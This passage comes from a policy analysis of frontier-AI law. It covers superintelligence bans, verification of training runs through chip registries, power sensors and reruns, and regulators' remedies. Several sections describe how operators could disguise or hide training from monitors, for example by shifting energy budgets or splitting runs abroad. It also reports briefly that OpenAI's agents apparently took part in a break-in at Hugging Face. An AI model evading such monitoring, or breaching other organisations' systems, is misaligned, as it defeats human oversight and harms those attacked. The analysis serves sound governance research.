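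The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the bans. The Council introduced its version in March 2026, and the final law followed about four months later. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. Ireland supported a ban but warned, in comments reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that loose drafting could have unintended consequences. That danger is greater for a ban on general models, which have many more legitimate uses than a nudification app.

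### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. As is normal for a petition, it does not specify who would judge whether those conditions had been met, or how far short of superintelligence a developer would have to stop, so a court could not apply it.

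The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and would monitor smaller runs starting at 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The unsold model's training run, on the 20,000 chips assumed earlier, would pass it in about 35 hours.

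Better methods produce more capable models with the same computation, so MIRI's draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as research on training a model across many scattered computers. An international technical body would administer the rules and could allow exceptions, such as for safety evaluations. The agreement would apply earlier than any other proposal here, since a researcher could break it by developing a better training algorithm before anyone had used it to train a large model.

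ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the UK Parliament in September 2026. The published draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who develops one intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life.

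Most of the draft deals with earlier steps, because prosecution would be of little use once such a system existed. It lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as facilitating the development of superintelligence and carry the same maximum sentence.

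The draft also takes up calls to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Section 14 would make it a criminal offence to work intentionally towards having AI systems carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" with material autonomy. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore keep using AI in its research if people approved each stage in advance.

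| Law or proposal | Covered activity | Trigger | Exemptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK abuse-image offence | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Somebody made or adapted the tool for that use | Crime prevention, intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the online safety regulator), authorised testers once regulations exist | Courts, with ministers authorising testers |
| UK intimate-image offence | Making, adapting, supplying | A reasonable person would see that use | Reasonable steps against misuse, crime prevention, intelligence agencies, Ofcom | Courts |
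| EU ban | Market placement, putting into service, use | Design or outputs | Most research and testing before release | Regulators and courts |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development | Superintelligence | None stated | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training and some research | FLOP limits and the type of research | Carve-outs such as safety evaluations | International technical body |
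| ControlAI's draft bill | Development, deployment, operation, automated AI research | Power over the state, precursor skills, autonomy in research | None for research or beneficial aims | Ministers set precautions, courts convict |

### Unplanned capabilities, evaluators and coding agents

A law worded like Britain's abuse-image offence would not cover the unsold model if the firm had only wanted a model that was better at programming. MIRI's limit would ban the training run regardless of the firm's intent or what the model turned out to do. But a firm could train a dangerous model within MIRI's limits if it used 9 × 10^23 FLOP and no restricted research.

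Under ControlAI's draft, a court would ask whether the firm was reckless, because it did not set out to improve the model's hacking. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the work produced a material improvement in a precursor skill. The court would then ask whether a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. The firm would have trouble claiming surprise, because developers know that models often get better at finding flaws as they get better at writing code. Ministers would also have to prescribe precautions against abilities that carry over into a precursor skill, and programming is the obvious example. The ban could therefore also restrict ordinary coding models.

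To find the limits of a model's abilities, an evaluator may retrain a copy to attack networks and then measure how well it does. ControlAI's draft would make this a crime because it deliberately improves a precursor skill. Good intentions would be no defence, nor would showing that the work was secondary to other research. The draft also binds the Crown, so the government's AI Security Institute would have no general exemption. Government inspectors could operate and test a company's systems, but the draft does not clearly allow them to retrain one.

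Testing a model without changing it is less of a problem, because the test reveals an ability without improving it. Giving the model better tools is harder to classify, because the draft covers AI systems, and a model with better tools may be a more capable system even though its weights are the same. ControlAI could fix most of these problems by copying the scheme for authorised testers in the *Crime and Policing Act*, with conditions on where the retrained copy is stored and when the evaluator must delete it.

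Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a training pipeline faster, and the agent chooses to rewrite the data-loading code, which makes each run a fifth shorter. If she approved its plan before it started, the agent did not have material autonomy under ControlAI's draft. If it tried 40 approaches overnight and she read the results in the morning, her approval came too late. The company could still argue that one faster pipeline isn't research "to a substantial extent", but this would be less convincing if hundreds of its agents were doing similar work.

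An engineer could also satisfy the approval rule by clicking "approve" every hour without reading anything. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, and it should add a matching rule for automated research.

MIRI's draft would prohibit research based on what it achieves, regardless of whether a person or an AI system does it. A faster data loader would probably remain legal because it saves time without getting more capability out of each computing operation. A new training method that gets more capability out of each operation would probably be banned, even if an engineer invented it with pencil and paper.

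### Purpose, negligence and strict liability

A purpose test suits abuse-image generators because there is usually evidence of the purpose, such as the training pictures, an advertisement or messages to buyers. Apart from authorised testers and investigators, hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to build such a tool. The purpose tests in weapons treaties also worked best for items with a single use. But one training run for a general model can improve its skill at programming, chemistry and hacking together, and the developer can honestly name a useful purpose for all of it.

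A prosecutor might try to prove intent from what the developer foresaw. English juries may find that a defendant intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain to follow from what he did. A developer whose forecasts showed that the next training run would greatly improve a model's hacking might then be found to have intended that improvement, even if it wanted only a model that was better at programming. This approach would penalize companies for forecasting carefully, because those that didn't would escape liability.

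A negligence standard avoids rewarding ignorance because it judges developers by what a careful developer would have known and done. ControlAI's draft uses a standard of "reckless disregard" that comes close to negligence. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, English criminal courts have generally treated defendants as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The draft would also criminalize failing to consider a risk that would have stopped a reasonable developer. Life imprisonment is a harsh maximum sentence for this. Gross negligence manslaughter has the same maximum in England, but it applies only when somebody has died.

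Courts would also need to know how a careful developer prevents a capability from emerging, and the industry has much less experience with that than with controlling a capability it already has. The draft leaves the answer to ministers, who would prescribe precautions such as filtering the training data and not rewarding dangerous skills in training. They would have to publish their reasoning and review it at least every six months. The draft tells courts to give no weight to extra precautions meant only to manage a superintelligent system's risks, so a company would get no credit for containing its model, however well it did so.

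Under strict liability, a developer would be guilty once its model had the capability, no matter what anyone knew or intended. This would make cases easier to prove but give developers a strong reason not to test their models. Courts are also reluctant to read serious crimes as strict liability offenses. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), federal agents had found a man with a rifle altered so it could fire automatically. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Supreme Court required the government to prove that he knew what the rifle could do. A developer whose model has an undiscovered ability to attack networks is in a similar position.

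Strict liability is fairer for a compute threshold, because a company can know in advance that a training run will exceed it. A legislature could combine strict liability for exceeding a compute limit with fines for neglecting required precautions, and reserve prison for people who deliberately build a prohibited capability. ControlAI's draft partly follows this structure by making failure to take the precautions a separate offence punishable by a fine. However, its penalty clause cites the wrong subsection and would need to be corrected.

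### Objections to a ban on development

One objection is that superintelligence has no settled definition. A House of Lords exchange in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), treated both its definition and its feasibility as matters of debate. Sobel has also supported a different definition, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must meet all three conditions under that wording, while the bill requires only that it can damage British security by defeating or evading the authorities. A specialised hacking system that disabled police and military networks might therefore meet the bill's definition without being especially intelligent in other ways.

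ControlAI can reply that the law should protect the state's ability to stay in control, and that the precursor skills are more concrete than the general definition. This is mostly right, but the meaning of "material" is still uncertain. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill, and evaluators will disagree about borderline cases.

A more serious objection is that the draft would prohibit useful work. A security company that trains an agent to break into clients' networks with their permission is improving a skill that could also be used without it. The draft expressly rules out a defence based on benefits. Sobel argues in an article for PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else. If he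 is right, no benefit would justify building one. But his argument doesn't apply to the security company's agent, which its owner can switch off, so the draft needs an exception for such work.

A British ban would also have limited reach, because the draft covers only activities that take place in substantial part in the UK, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that one country can't solve the problem alone. It proposes that Britain ban development at home and then build a coalition of states for a global prohibition. ControlAI's draft would require the government to seek such an agreement. MIRI proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would cover far more of the world's frontier training. It concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

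The British bill has little chance of becoming law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely do, because Parliament gives them so little time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support this one, though it is considering narrower measures against risks to national security. The abuse-image offence would be an obvious template for those measures. Parliament could make it a crime to train a model for use in building a biological weapon, and let ministers authorise people to test whether models can help build one. Such a law would cover a terrorist group's model before anyone used it, but not the unsold model.

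## Verifying what developers do before release

A ban on training, or a duty that starts with internal use, only works if outsiders can find out whether a company has trained or used a model. This is fairly easy at some stages and close to impossible at others.

### What an outsider can see at each stage

The firm with the unsold model needed 20,000 chips before it could start training. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster needs 28 megawatts, roughly what 23,000 American homes use. The chip seller would know about the order, the power company would know about the demand for electricity, and a satellite could photograph the building.

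Once training began, outsiders could tell that the chips were in use, but not what they were being used for. The five months of internal use added almost no evidence, because the firm could run the model on chips it already had. Selling access would have let outsiders see how the model behaved, and publishing the weights would have let anyone test it. A regulator therefore has the most evidence before the model exists and after the public has access to it.

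### The jurisdiction circle

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in regulating internal models. A regulator normally first establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information about it and checks whether the company has complied. But whether the law covers an internal model depends on how much computation went into it, what it can do and how staff use it. Only the company has those facts, and the regulator can't demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

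Their clearest example is S.2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Under the bill, the Department of Energy could in practice demand material only from developers it already knew about. A company could use a powerful internal model for years in violation of the bill, and the department would find out only if an employee reported it or the company released the model.

The circle combines a lack of legal power with a lack of knowledge, and the lack of power is easier to fix. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give federal labour officials their records, arguing in part that the wage law did not cover them. The Supreme Court held that the officials could get the records first and settle coverage later. A legislature could expressly give an AI regulator the same power.

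That power is useful only if the regulator knows whom to ask. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American frontier developers, so a regulator could question all of them every few months. It would have more trouble with a firm nobody has heard of, or with a model that a well-known firm doesn't mention.

### Registers, summaries and incident reports

New York's RAISE Act partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The resulting register, which California lacks, identifies companies but not the models they use internally or what those models can do. It also relies on companies to file, although one with more than $500 million in revenue is hard to overlook.

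The confidential summaries that both states require cover internal models that officials might otherwise never hear about. A summary records what the company claimed and when, which will matter if the claims turn out to be false. But the state doesn't receive the underlying test results, so it has to trust the company's account. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

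Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They see the law as relying on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims. They accept that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also expect early decisions, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, to shape the state's approach for years. This seems right, because officials can't check whether a company has followed a vague framework.

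California will have to compete for people who can do the checking. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives the summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Incident reports are more specific than summaries. New York gives a company 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives it 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report is good evidence that something went wrong, but the lack of one proves very little, because the company may not have noticed the incident. OpenAI worked out what its agents had probably done to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

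OpenAI has since asked California to go further. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get around another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would probably notice more incidents this way, but the state would still have to trust them to watch carefully and report what they found.

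### Whistleblowers, auditors and inspectors

Employees can reveal things that a company leaves out of its summaries. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on their response to each report. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, removing protection from contractors, among others. An ordinary engineer at the firm with the unsold model may therefore not qualify. The same is true of its outside evaluator, who probably knows more about the model than anyone else outside the firm.

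Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections in all three state laws, while Kwon and Casper find none in the RAISE Act. The difference may matter less than it seems, because New York's general labour law already protects workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

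Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when many people know about it. If each of 50 insiders has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five insiders, the chance is under 10%. A frontier training run involves many staff, but a handful of researchers could give an internal model dangerous permissions without telling anyone else.

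From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which Mondaq describes as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can compare a company's claims with its logs and question its staff. But if the auditor uses the company's own framework as the standard, a clean audit shows only that the company kept its promises, even if they were weak. The annual schedule is also a problem, because the firm with the unsold model could begin and end its five months of internal use between audits.

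An audit's reliability also depends on the auditor. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that California's legislature has passed SB 813, which requires the state, by January 2028, to certify organisations that can test frontier models. Certification would show that the state had vetted a tester, but it would not settle who pays. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This does not mean that METR's findings were biased, but a company under investigation shouldn't be able to limit the inquiry by withholding free access.

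In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present all year could see internal use that an annual auditor would miss. METR's 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, whether or not they were part of that pledge, show how much evaluators can learn from long access. They also show the main weakness of such arrangements, because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Because the access is voluntary, the company can also end it.

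A legal right of inspection would not depend on the company's goodwill. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug trials, where companies send the regulator their plans and results before and during testing. An inspector who arrived unannounced at an AI company could check which models staff were using and what permissions those models had. But the inspector would mostly have to read logs written by the company's own software, unlike a chemical weapons inspector, who can check a tank.

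### Counting chips and checking records

Technical verification is meant to produce evidence that developers can't easily fake. Yonadav Shavit set out an early plan in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep records of each training run to account for those snapshots. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

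In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent verification methods: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They divide the task into checking that declared computing happened as the company described and checking that there was no undeclared computing. They think states could eventually be confident of both. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the methods that rely on chips, taps and sensors, because engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

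A chip registry helps find undeclared computing. It can show who bought the chips and, if the chips report their location, where they are, but not what they are used for. It is much more useful for detecting large training runs than small ones. The table assumes a 180-day run and, as before, chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Chips needed | Power |
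|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois thresholds | 16,000 | 23 megawatts |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 1,600 | 2.3 megawatts |
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed limit on training | 160 | 230 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | MIRI's proposed limit on post-training | 16 | 23 kilowatts |

Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months. A training run at the American threshold easily meets that scale, but one at the EU's threshold is borderline. MIRI's limits are far below that scale. A developer could hide 160 chips in an ordinary commercial building and 16 almost anywhere.

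Training records help inspectors check how much computing a developer declares. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each saved copy and of the data used in between, so that any later changes can be detected. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Repeating 300 would catch at least one false interval about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 is 0.951. This would cost about 3% as much as the original run, or around $5 million for the unsold model.

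Rerun results rarely match the originals exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. So the inspector has to allow small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues list data and code designed to fool partial reruns as an open research problem. Even an accurate record of one training run is no evidence that the company didn't carry out another elsewhere.

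### Telling training from use

An agreement that banned large training runs but let companies run existing models would need a way to tell the two apart. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, and each update of the weights leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine chip models. They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with ordinary use, and improved the classifier over five rounds. It did worst on new disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked, detecting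 43–87% of them. These results assume that the operator can't fake the readings, and preventing that would require tamper-resistant hardware.

Even with 98.2% accuracy, the classifier could raise many false alarms if training is rare. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training, so in a data centre where only 1% of periods involved training, about three quarters of its alarms would be false. A regulator could wait for repeated alarms before acting, but an operator who knew this could train in short bursts to avoid triggering them.

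In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own sensor around the power cable of a single chip to avoid faked readings. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tested four ways of disguising training, each new to the classifier. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. In the fourth, the operator makes small updates to an add-on to the model between long stretches of ordinary use. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during an update raised the detection rate for this disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. To use this method, a regulator would have to install the sensors and probably keep people on site.

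Another method checks whether a chip is doing only the work a company has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's normal electrical pattern while it was idle or running a model, then set a monitor to raise an alarm when the pattern differed. In the main test, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours.

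The monitor depends heavily on the recordings of normal work that set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 normal samples, the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely and gave no sign that it had stopped working. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the monitor on known training runs. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

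Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computation took place. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore use less energy on its declared work and use the energy it saves for hidden work. Suppose a declared operation could plausibly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and a hidden one uses 1. If the operator ran its declared operations at 1 unit each, it could hide one operation for every two it declared, as long as the chips had time for both, and the total energy would still be plausible for the declared work alone.

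On one type of Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found a way to hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity, because hidden work can use a faster number format. This upper limit fell to 5.9% if the inspector could rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions.

These are large amounts at frontier scale. Suppose each of the unsold model's 20,000 chips could perform at most 10^15 operations a second. Over the 174 days of training, the cluster could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in total. If the same percentages applied, 41% would be enough to train a second model of the same size in secret. Even 5.9% would be about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold.

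Putting one sensor on a whole data centre would be cheaper than putting one on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, tests the single-sensor approach on simulated power readings because they had no real ones.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the distinction

The three classification experiments on real chips did not include reinforcement learning, although it has become an important part of frontier training. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as a repeating loop:

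1. The developer gives the current model a batch of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. The model makes several attempts at each one. Engineers call these attempts rollouts.
3. A program scores the attempts, for example by testing the code.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
5. The machines that generate attempts receive the new weights, and the loop starts again.

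In the second step, the chips are only running the model, with the same kind of software that companies use to serve customers. Gholipour and colleagues measured this step at 49–58% of the time, while earlier studies they cite found about 70%, 85% or, for long answers, more than 90%. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) also finds that generating attempts takes most of the time.

By a rough calculation, generating text can take most of the chip time even though training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it. Under the earlier assumptions, a chip performs a quarter as many useful operations a second when it generates text, so generation takes 57% of the chip time if the developer trains on every token. Developers also discard some attempts, because the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. If they discard half, generation takes 73%. A perfect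 classifier would label all of that time as use, even though the developer is generating the text to train the model.

Developers can also run the two kinds of work on separate machines. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a small group of machines updated the weights and a larger group only generated attempts. A power sensor on a machine in the larger group would correctly show that it was running a model, but not that it was doing so for training. A network tap might reveal this, because those machines receive new weights after every update, which serving customers doesn't ordinarily require.

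Development and deployment overlap legally as well as technically. Suppose a company's coding agent fixes real bugs during the day, and at night the company scores the fixes and trains the model on the best ones. The daytime work is internal deployment when it happens and becomes part of a training run a few hours later. No sensor could detect in the afternoon which fixes will be used for training, because the company might not have decided yet.

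*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that most existing tools for governing computation were designed for training.

### Secrecy and computing abroad

Power and temperature readings don't reveal a company's code or data, so companies may accept them more readily than they would accept inspectors with access to everything. But the readings also can't show whether a use is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that a model produces very similar chip activity whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Readings from the unsold model's chips could not show whether it was fixing the firm's software or attacking a power company.

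To find that out, an inspector has to read the model's inputs and outputs or test the model directly, which gives the inspector access to the company's most valuable secrets. Giving the inspector a copy of the weights also creates another copy that somebody could steal. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on small clusters that both the inspector and the company can physically secure, and letting only the result leave, but somebody would first have to build those clusters.

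A developer can make verification harder by dividing a training run among several cloud providers in different countries, so that each sees only a run below the legal threshold. Rahman and Tajdari explain that providers could detect this by comparing records, but only if each can recognise training on its own chips.

Reinforcement learning makes it easier to divide training between countries, because a company could update the weights at home and generate the model's attempts at tasks abroad. The unsold model's two-terabyte file takes under half an hour to send over a fast connection, and some training methods tolerate attempts from a slightly outdated version. The home regulator would then see a much smaller cluster than the project used. It could order the company to report its foreign computing, but it would need the other country's cooperation or a supplier's records to check the report.

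### What each kind of rule requires

The three main rules a legislature might choose require quite different evidence.

| Rule | What the regulator must find out | Most useful evidence | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a compute limit | That no group of chips carried out such a run | Chip registry, sensors, reruns of recorded training | Use a small hidden cluster, chips abroad or disguised reinforcement learning |
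| Limit on internal deployment | Who used the model, for what and with which permissions | Access logs, embedded evaluators, whistleblowers | Call the use testing, or keep it to a few trusted staff |
| Ban on release | Whether outsiders can use or download the model | Ordinary public observation, test purchases, customer records | Supply a few customers in secret |

A ban on training needs the most new technology to verify, though it helps that very large runs require thousands of chips. Verification gets weaker as the compute limit gets lower, so MIRI's draft agreement would be much harder to check than a ban at 10^26 FLOP.

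Sensors are least useful for enforcing a limit on internal deployment. A chip does the same work whether an employee, a customer or an evaluator is using the model, so the regulator has to rely on people and access records. If a law allows evaluation but forbids ordinary use, someone has to judge why an engineer ran the model. If the law instead requires the company to encrypt the finished weights and give an outside evaluator one of the two keys needed to unlock them, the regulator can check when the evaluator unlocked them and for how long. The company could still cheat by keeping a spare copy, but an employee who found one would have clear evidence of a violation.

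A ban on release is by far the easiest to check when the product is public, because a company can't secretly sell to the public. A private sale is harder to detect, since the model may stay on the same servers and the customer may have as much reason as the developer to keep quiet. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can confirm the release, but other people will have already downloaded the model by the time a regulator sees it.

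## Enforcement and orders to stop

A regulator with evidence that a company is building or using a dangerous model needs a remedy that fits what the company is doing. A ban on sales doesn't affect a model that is not for sale, and an order to stop training is useless once training has finished. The federal proposals of 2026 differ mainly in which acts the government could stop, what evidence it would need, and who would decide.

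### Remedies for each stage

An order refusing release stops a developer from offering a model to outsiders, but it does not prevent theft or internal use. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the regulator has to issue the order before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. A mistaken refusal delays the developer's income and keeps the model from people who would have used it well, such as programmers looking for flaws in their own software. The regulator can reverse the refusal in a day, but the developer may already have lost customers to a competitor.

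An order restricting access applies to a model that customers already use. The developer can close accounts or disable a single capability within minutes, and reverse either step as quickly. But if the order is mistaken, a hospital that has built the model into its work is cut off without warning and may not recover its losses. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would have officials consider also requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

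An order to halt internal use prevents a model from damaging outside systems or helping to build its successor, and it is easy to reverse. If the order is mistaken, engineers lose a tool and the company may lose a safeguard. Anthropic, for example, had an older model check the actions of new ones, so an order against the older model would have removed that check. The order also needs an exception for testing, so that people can find out whether the company has fixed the problem.

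An order to stop a training run prevents the model from gaining new abilities, but the latest snapshot keeps its existing ones, so the regulator may also have to stop staff from using it. The developer can resume from that snapshot and loses little work, so the main cost is idle chips. At $2 an hour each, the 20,000 chips that trained the unsold model cost $960,000 a day. A mistaken halt of 45 days would waste about $43 million, unless the firm found other work for the chips.

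Securing the weights costs little and prevents theft, so it is the remedy a regulator is least likely to regret. Deleting them prevents both theft and use, but only if nobody has kept a copy, and it is the only irreversible remedy. If the regulator was wrong, the firm would have to spend $170 million and almost six months retraining the model. Deletion would also destroy investigators' best evidence of what the model could do.

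One precedent for ordering deletion is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 requirement that Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a company under an emergency order to preserve its model weights. This seems right for an emergency, when officials have had little time to check the facts. A regulator can reasonably act on weaker evidence when it can undo the order, but should need a much stronger case to order deletion.

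### Fines and market powers

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a failure to follow its own safety framework. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is roughly the cost of renting the unsold model's chips for a day. SB 53 does not let the state order a company to stop using a model.

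The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

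The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. If the firm with the unsold model earned nothing, its maximum fine would be about a tenth of what it spent on training.

Withdrawal and recall come from product law and have little effect on a model that was never on the market. The Act defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from deployers or disabling it. If the only copy is on the developer's servers and only its staff use it, there is no supply chain to interrupt and there are no deployers to return it. The ban in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, S.2938, has the same limit because it covers only release.

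If Recital 97 means the unsold model counts as placed on the market, the Commission could ask the firm to reduce the risks of using the model internally and fine the firm if it refuses. If the model doesn't count, the firm is not its provider, and the Commission can't fine anyone over it. A company that sells other models in the EU may still cooperate to protect that business, but the Commission would probably need to find a problem with those other models before it could restrict them.

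### The export restriction of June 2026

The US government has interrupted access to frontier models once, without a law written for the purpose. It directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Anthropic said it could not easily verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users on 12 June.

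On 26 June more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though some limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The directive's legal basis was export control. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the transfer happens in California. This probably explains why the government addressed users' nationality although its concern was the models' safeguards.

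An order on this basis restricts foreign nationals' access, which does not by itself stop a company from training its next model. An American engineer who uses a model on an American server exports nothing. The company's foreign employees are a harder case, since their access could count as an export. METR later found three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, so at least one may well have been in training while customers were cut off.

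The directive worked quickly but was badly targeted, because American customers lost both models under an order about foreigners. Slaughter and May's article, an interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, also raises the concern that only a few officials make these decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly handled Amazon's complaint about Mythos, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

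The government's other new instrument, Executive Order 14409, lets agencies examine the most capable models for 30 days before wider release if the developer agrees. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Slaughter and May report that the period was originally 90 days and that the final order requires no approval before release.

### What each federal proposal would stop

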